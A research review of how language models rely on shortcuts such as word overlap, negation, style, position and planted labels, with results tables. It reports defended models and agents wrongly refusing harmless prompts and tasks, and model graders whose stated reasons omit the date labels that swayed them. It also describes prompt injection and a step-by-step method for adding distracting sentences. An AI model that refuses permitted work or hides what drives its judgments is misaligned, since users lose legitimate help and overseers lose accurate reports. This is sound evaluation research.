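Over the whole dataset, "not" had a coverage of 64% and a productivity of 61%. A model that chose the warrant with "not" where possible and guessed otherwise would score 0.64 × 61% + 0.36 × 50% ≈ 57%. In the test set, productivity was only 52%, so "not" by itself explains almost none of BERT's test score. But the dataset had many other cues, including "is", "do" and "are", and BERT's best run scored 71% when given only the warrants.

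Niven and Kao attribute the remaining six points to cues in the claims and reasons. Their evidence for this is weak because it relies on the best of 20 runs in each setting, and the typical run did worse when they added the reason or the claim to the warrants. In a much more convincing test, they added a copy of each example with the claim negated, so that the wrong warrant became the right one. A model that ignores the claim will choose the same warrant both times and be right once. BERT's median score fell to 50.5%, and its best to 53%.

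This rules out comprehension of the arguments but leaves two explanations. The cues may have been enough to make comprehension unnecessary, or BERT may have lacked the necessary information about search engines and monopolies. Both are plausible with only 1,210 training examples.

### Matching words between two texts

Other shortcuts depend on how the two texts match. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) studies the word-overlap rule and two narrower ones. Each narrower rule is a special case of the one above it in the table. The last two columns show how many MNLI training pairs support or contradict each rule.

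| Answer "entailment" if the hypothesis is ... | Example where the rule fails | Supporting | Contradicting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 | 261 |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 1,274 | 72 |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 1,004 | 58 |

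McCoy and colleagues generated the 30,000 sentence pairs in HANS from templates, so that the rules would give the wrong answer for half of them. They trained four models, including BERT, on MNLI, and all four nearly always answered "entailment" on HANS. The models' accuracy was almost perfect where the rules worked and in most cases below 10% where the rules failed, compared with 50% for random guessing. Crowd workers scored 75% where the rules worked and 77% where they failed, so the rules don't explain human errors.

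Rare words can't explain these results. HANS uses simple words such as "doctor" and "danced", and when a pair depended on how a particular verb behaves, McCoy and colleagues used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction. Evidence against the rules was rare, however. Only 261 of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs contradicted the broadest rule, and about half of those had a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those pairs with a second shortcut, such as treating an unmatched negation as a contradiction.

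A missing capability wasn't the main cause either. BERT scored 0% on pairs of sentences that differed only in who did what to whom, such as "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". But McCoy and colleagues point to earlier work in which BERT did well on a grammatical task that requires telling subjects from objects. When they added 30,000 pairs similar to those in HANS to the training data, all the models did very well except one that ignores word order. BERT could evidently use word order in these pairs once it was trained on examples that required it. But the improvement only partly generalized. When the added pairs included passive sentences that didn't imply the hypothesis but none that did, BERT misclassified every passive test example that did imply it, probably because it had learned to treat passives as a sign of non-entailment.

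Word matching also misleads models that judge whether two questions mean the same thing. *HuaSLIM* (Ren and Xiong, 2023) describes PAWS, a test set of question pairs that share most of their words but usually differ in meaning. Models trained on ordinary question pairs do worse on it than random guessing. The link between "not" and false claims in fact verification is more like the cues in SNLI hypotheses, because a model can use it without comparing two texts.

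In question answering, a misleading match can come from a single added sentence. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. One question asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the paragraph gave the answer, John Elway. Jia and Liang added that "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Their program makes such sentences in four steps:

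1. It changes the question's meaning by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones.
2. It picks a false answer of the same type as the real one.
3. It combines the two into a statement.
4. Crowd workers correct the grammar and reject any statement that conflicts with the real answer. From up to five versions, the program uses the one that harms the model's answer most.

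Across 16 published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. People's score fell from 92.6 to 79.5, partly because people make occasional slips and the program picks the worst of several attempts. When the program instead used one randomly chosen sentence per question, people scored 89.2, while the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely averaged about 43.

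A further experiment measured how much the matching words contributed. The program now added nonsense sequences and kept changing their words to make the model's answer worse. The four models' average score fell from 75.7 to 46.1 when the program could use only the 1,000 or so most common English words, and to 6.7 when it could also use words from the question.

Jia and Liang distinguish two kinds of error. A model is oversensitive if it changes its answer when the meaning stays the same, as a review classifier does when "film" becomes "films". It is overstable if it treats texts as equivalent when their meanings differ, as the question-answering model did with the Super Bowl and the Champ Bowl. Synonym attacks like TextFooler test only for oversensitivity, so a model could withstand them all and still be badly overstable.

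### Using saliency to rewrite questions

Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, used saliency to find overstability. They ran integrated gradients on three question-answering models to see which words of the question mattered. One model answered questions about pictures. Asked "how symmetrical are the white bricks on either side of the building", it correctly answered "very", but only a few words, such as "how" and "bricks", had high scores. It gave the same answer when asked how spherical the bricks were or how fast the bricks were speaking.

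The model kept more than half of its accuracy when the researchers deleted every word except "color" from all the questions. This is less striking given that it kept 44% with no question at all. Both figures suggest that it often guessed a likely answer from the picture.

They then wrote meaningless introductions from high-saliency words, such as "in not a lot of words". The model that answers questions about pictures got 61.1% of the original questions right, but only 19% right with every one of three such introductions. With three introductions made of low-saliency words, such as "tell me", it got 46.9% right every time. The accuracy of a model that answers questions about tables fell from 33.5% to 3.3% with high-saliency phrases and to 27.1% with low-saliency ones. The saliency scores therefore helped find harmful words, although the high-saliency introductions to the picture questions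 were also mostly longer than the low-saliency ones.

The table model had another shortcut. It answered the question "which nation earned the most gold medals" by taking the first row, because medal tables usually list the leading country first. Its accuracy fell to 23% on tables with altered rows.

Saliency also helped predict when Jia and Liang's distracting sentences would work on a third model. In a set of 1,000 attacks, those whose added sentence left out a high-saliency noun or adjective from the question failed 63% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. Saliency can therefore show which question words an attacker should repeat, but it can't show that the model is comparing the question with the passage.

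### Tone and style

Some cues are spread over a whole text. Zhou and colleagues planted seven kinds of cue from three classes in reviews and short comments. Occurrence cues were particular words, such as "honestly", one of 15 synonyms for it, or the name of a country instead of a city. For style cues, a language model rewrote texts in formal or casual English, or to sound like Shakespeare or Hemingway. For concept cues, reviews of how a beer felt in the mouth also contained remarks about its smell or appearance. In the training data, the cue became more common as the rating rose. In one of the two test sets, it became less common as the rating rose.

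BERT relied on all seven shortcuts. On Yelp reviews, its macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the individual labels, was 0.61 when formal language went with high ratings, as in training, and 0.40 when the link was reversed. Zhou and colleagues applied SHAP, a saliency method that averages a token's effect over many combinations of the other tokens, only to the occurrence cues. For the top rating, "honestly" had an average score of 1.58, while other tokens were close to zero. When the cue could be any of 15 synonyms, the average score per cue token was only 0.33, about a fifth as high, yet F1 fell two thirds as much as it did with "honestly". Part of the drop in score arises because some synonyms contain several tokens, which share the score. Still, the result suggests how a cue can affect many predictions while being hard to see in highlighted text, especially if the cue is a style,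 which is spread over many more tokens.

Style and tone can mislead detectors of false news almost completely. In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 to rewrite true and false texts so that, for example, one label was paired with formal language and the other with informal, then reversed the pairing for the test. The table shows average accuracy over 16 datasets. BERT and DeBERTa were trained on the rewritten texts, while Mistral and Llama 3 were only prompted.

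| Feature linked to the label (Wan and colleagues) | BERT | DeBERTa | Mistral, prompted | Llama 3, prompted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (ordinary data) | 78.1% | 80.2% | 53.9% | 58.8% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 9.1% | 19.2% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Formal or informal tone | 8.8% | 6.7% | 54.3% | 56.4% |
| Simple or complex words | 7.0% | 6.4% | 54.3% | 56.9% |
| Young or elderly author | 73.4% | 74.6% | 54.5% | 53.8% |

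Detectors trained with sentiment, tone or word choice as the planted cue were wrong about nine times in ten, so they had learned the cue instead of anything about truth. Those trained with the sentiment cue worked reasonably well as sentiment classifiers. Using the author's age as the cue had little effect, but human readers couldn't tell the "young" and "elderly" versions apart either, so the rewriting had probably failed to create a cue.

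In the attacks on film-review classifiers, the question was whether models handle rare words badly. In the results for simple and complex words, word frequency was a superficial correlate of the label, and the detectors learned it very well.

Real texts can contain such cues without being rewritten. Wan and colleagues selected texts from Pheme, a collection of rumours, so that sentiment predicted the label in the training set and the link was reversed in the test set. DeBERTa scored 31.0%, compared with 89.7% after training on a random selection of the same size. Judging by the percentages, the test set probably had only a few dozen texts. In some of the other datasets, the selection made no difference or raised accuracy.

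### Position and trigger words in defended models

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in text a language model will read, such as a web page, to make the model disobey its user or developer. Developers defend against it by training models on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models trained this way had learned to recognise attacks or only what attacks usually look like.

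In the training data, the attack usually comes late in the prompt. Li and colleagues therefore put two harmless exam questions in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the questions in first place and 90% of those in second place. Without the defence, it refused 4% or fewer in either place. StruQ teaches a model to obey instructions in one marked part of the prompt and ignore any in the part marked as data, so refusing the second question is an error only if it appears in the instruction part.

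Li and colleagues also tested filters that check a prompt before the main model reads it. They used 113 harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks, then removed those words. The table shows how often the filters rejected harmless prompts.

| Filter (Li and colleagues) | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with attack words | Same prompts, attack words removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
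| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues say that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by as much as 50%. That figure compares the first two columns, which are for different prompts. The last two columns are a fairer comparison because only the trigger words differ, and they show a much smaller effect for most filters. Removing the words cut ProtectAIv2's rejections by 30 percentage points, but LakeraGuard's by only 11 and Deepset's by one. Something else about these prompts, perhaps their topic or format, must account for most of LakeraGuard's rejections.

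In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) found similar problems in agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Agents trained to resist attacks in outside text often failed on the first step of a harmless task, before they had read any such text. They also refused harmless technical writing that used words such as "bypass" and "override". A newer version of one defence largely avoided both problems, so this kind of training does not inevitably cause them.

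### Labels that sway model graders

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other models. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, cite earlier findings that such graders favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and answers they wrote themselves. In their own tests, the researchers asked six models to choose the better of two answers, each followed by an invented label, such as a date or a description of the author. The researchers then swapped the labels without changing the answers. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes a similar test with only dates and sources.

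Dates had some of the largest effects. In a test on creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text 71 percentage points more often when that text was labelled 2025 and the second 1950 than when the labels were swapped. For GPT-4o, the difference was 16 points on creative writing and 30 on factual explanations. A date has some relevance to a factual explanation, since one from 1950 may well be outdated, but it is much harder to justify as a reason for preferring one story to another.

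The graders also had to explain each choice, and most of them never mentioned the date. When grading factual explanations, Qwen3-235B mentioned the date 57% of the time, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. A grader's stated reasons are therefore a poor way to discover a cue, and a grader that mentions a cue may still be influenced by it. Swapping the labels is a better test, though someone has to think of the label first. The same is true of the opinions attached to mathematics solutions, which misled models even without extra training.

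### The tasks side by side

Like many of the classifier failures, these failures occur because models rely on a simple feature that worked in training and on ordinary tests. The tests that exposed them all separate that feature from the correct answer, either by hiding part of the input, reversing a correlation, or adding something irrelevant.

The main difference is whether the shortcut is tied to a single word that saliency methods can highlight. Cues such as "nobody" in a hypothesis can receive a high saliency score, and Haraguchi and colleagues found that most of the rules their saliency-based search extracted from an inference model involved words in the hypothesis. Word overlap, position, length and style don't belong to any one token, so there is no single word to highlight. Word rarity also explains little outside the synonym attacks, since most of the words involved are common ones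 like "not", "no" and "is", and Jia and Liang's attack worked using only common words.

| Task | Where the cue lies | How it entered the data | Test that exposed it | Could highlighted words show it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film-review sentiment | One word or a rating | Reviewers' habits; labels based on ratings | Replacing words | Yes, if the method is faithful |
| Inference, hypothesis only | Words and length of one text | Crowd workers' habits | Hiding the premise | Words yes, length no |
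| Inference, word overlap | Relation between texts | Few counterexamples | HANS | No |
| Argument comprehension | Common words in the warrants | Uneven wording of right and wrong warrants | Negating the claims | Partly |
| Fact verification | Negation in the claim | Wording of false claims | Balancing the claims | Yes |
| Paraphrase detection | Relation between texts | Matching words usually meant the same question | PAWS | No |
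| Questions about passages | Words shared with the question | Matching usually gave the answer | Adding a sentence | Partly |
| Questions about pictures and tables | Generic question words; row order | Predictable answers; sorted tables | Adding phrases; changing rows | Words yes, row order no |
| Misinformation detection | Tone and vocabulary | Selection or deliberate rewriting | Reversing the link | Rarely |
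| Injection defence | Position; typical attack words | Attack examples that look alike | Harmless prompts | Words yes, position no |
| Model grading | Label beside the answer | Unknown; no training on the labels | Swapping the labels | In principle |

### Do larger or reasoning models rely less on shortcuts?

Zhou and colleagues give the most direct evidence on size. They trained BERT and three Llama models on the same planted cues. The table shows the average drops in macro F1, in points out of 100, when they reversed the link between cue and label.

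| Class of cue (from the figures of Zhou and colleagues) | BERT | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion | Llama 3, 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occurrence | 35 | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Style | 37 | 19 | 24 | 25 |
| Concept | 17 | 2 | 5 | 12 |

The Llama models relied on the cues much less than did BERT, which is far smaller. Among the Llama models, however, the 13-billion-parameter model did worse than the smaller one in all three classes, though this may be partly chance. Most of the difference comes from a single result, a fall of 56 points on Yelp reviews with the word "honestly", which was not statistically significant. Without that result, the two models have nearly the same average.

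Style was the hardest class for all four models. Llama 3 did no better on it than the older Llama 2 models, despite having more and better pretraining data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a more capable model may pick up subtle features more easily and so be more vulnerable to subtle shortcuts. Niven and Kao noticed something similar in 2019 with BERT, which relied less on "not" than weaker models did, because it had learned when to ignore that word and use other cues.

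Language models with billions of parameters can learn shortcuts. When Zhou and colleagues trained models of this size on texts with a planted style, the models learned it. Wan and colleagues prompted models of similar size, and the results hardly changed when the cue was reversed. This does not show that the models resist shortcuts, because they were never trained on the rewritten texts and so could not have learned the planted link. They also scored only slightly better than chance on most of the tests.

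Avoiding task-specific training doesn't fully protect against shortcuts either. The graders in Marioriyad and colleagues' tests had no training on the invented labels, yet the labels still affected their judgments, presumably because of associations from their general training. Larger size didn't protect them, since Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, was nearly as sensitive to dates as Gemma 3, which has 27 billion.

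There is much less evidence about the effect of reasoning. Added refusals still misled the guard that reasoned before judging a chatbot's responses. The graders' explanations don't test this effect, because the required format put the choice before the reason. All six graders also date from 2024 or 2025. Running the label-swapping test on a recent model with reasoning on and then off would measure the effect directly.
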